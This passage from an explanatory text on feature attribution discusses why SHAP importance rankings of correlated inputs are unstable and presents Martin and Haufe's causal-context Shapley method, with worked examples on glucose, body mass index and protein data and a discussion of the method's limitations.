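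*The Attribution Impossibility* explains why rankings of correlated inputs are unstable. Suppose two equally good models disagree about which of two inputs matters more. A single ranking for both models, without ties, must put one input first and so contradict one of the models. Computing SHAP values more precisely doesn't remove this contradiction.

In breast cancer data, for example, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98. Among 50 boosted tree models trained with different random seeds, 48% of pairs ranked these two inputs in opposite orders of importance. A survey in the same paper found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets.

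Part of the instability in the breast cancer data came from using different test examples for each model. The share of input pairs with unstable rankings fell from 37% to 23% when all the models used the same training and test data. Sampling noise in SHAP seems to matter less. For neural networks, repeating KernelSHAP on a single model gave unstable rankings for 11% of the pairs, compared with 87% across 20 retrained models.

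The proposed remedy is to average the absolute SHAP values of many models and report a tie when two inputs cannot be separated. In synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the rate of disagreement from 18.7% to 3.7%. For perimeter and area, the rate was still 29.8% with 25 models. It fell to zero with 50, but the study had only 50 models for these data, so there was only one such average and no other to compare it with.

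Two models that rank the inputs differently might still both predict a higher risk for larger perimeters and larger areas. Monotonicity constraints would set both directions, but the ranking could still depend on chance.

### Adding causal knowledge with cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe propose a version of the Shapley formula that prevents suppressors from getting misleading signs. They call it causal context Shapley, or cc-Shapley. It explains the outcome $Y$ directly instead of the output of one trained model. When input $j$ joins a set $S$ of other inputs, its contribution is

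$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid X_j,\,do(S)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(S)\bigr].$$

Here $do(S)$ means that someone sets the inputs in $S$ from outside, which cuts them off from their usual causes. The contributions get the same weights as in the ordinary formula.

In the breakfast example, a doctor who observes a glucose reading of 140 learns something about both diabetes and breakfast. If someone set the patient's glucose to 140 artificially, the doctor would learn nothing about either from the reading. Knowing the size of the breakfast would then not change the probability of diabetes, so carbohydrate gets a cc-Shapley value of zero. Glucose still gets positive values when it is high, and the calculation of those values still takes the breakfast into account.

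A second simulation predicts diabetes from body mass index, fasting glucose and average blood sugar. A high body mass index makes diabetes more likely and raises both blood measurements. Ordinary Shapley values condition on those measurements, so they are negative for a high body mass index, while the cc-Shapley values are positive.

Martin and Haufe also used real data on eight proteins whose causal relations are known, predicting the amount of one protein, PKA, from the others. High levels of another protein, PKC, were associated with slightly higher levels of PKA, but PKC's ordinary Shapley values showed a mixed or even negative relation. The cc-Shapley values showed the slight positive relation. The true attributions are unknown, so this result shows that cc-Shapley agrees with the simple association, but not necessarily that it is correct.

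Looking at each input alone would also avoid the problem with suppressors, but it would miss inputs that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with the product of two independent inputs that are each 0 or 1, although each of those inputs carries some information alone. A better example is an outcome that is 1 when exactly one of two coins lands heads, because neither coin alone predicts the outcome but both together determine it.

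Earlier causal variants handle the breakfast problem less well. Causal Shapley values still give carbohydrate a negative role. Do-Shapley gives no credit to any input when the outcome causes the inputs, as diabetes causes high glucose. Asymmetric Shapley values work in this example after some modification, but Martin and Haufe found them inconsistent when one input acts through another.

cc-Shapley requires knowledge that analysts often lack. They need a diagram of which variables cause which, and they must assume that no hidden variable affects several of them. An algorithm can recover the diagram from data in special cases, such as linear relations with noise that is not normally distributed. Martin and Haufe used such an algorithm for 3,000 simulated linear systems, but say that other cases often require expert knowledge. The computation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. With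 eight inputs, each has 128 possible sets of other inputs, and every set requires fitting two models.

Even with a correct diagram, cc-Shapley does not give the effect of changing an input, because it sets the other inputs and only observes the one it explains. Suppose the subscription company could measure product need and used only that and the discount as inputs. When the discount is added first, a 10-point larger discount goes with a drop of about 0.80 in the log-odds of renewal, because customers with larger discounts need the product less. When product need is added first, the same increase in the discount raises the log-odds by 0.035, which is the discount's effect. The cc-Shapley value averages these two changes, so it falls by about 0.38.
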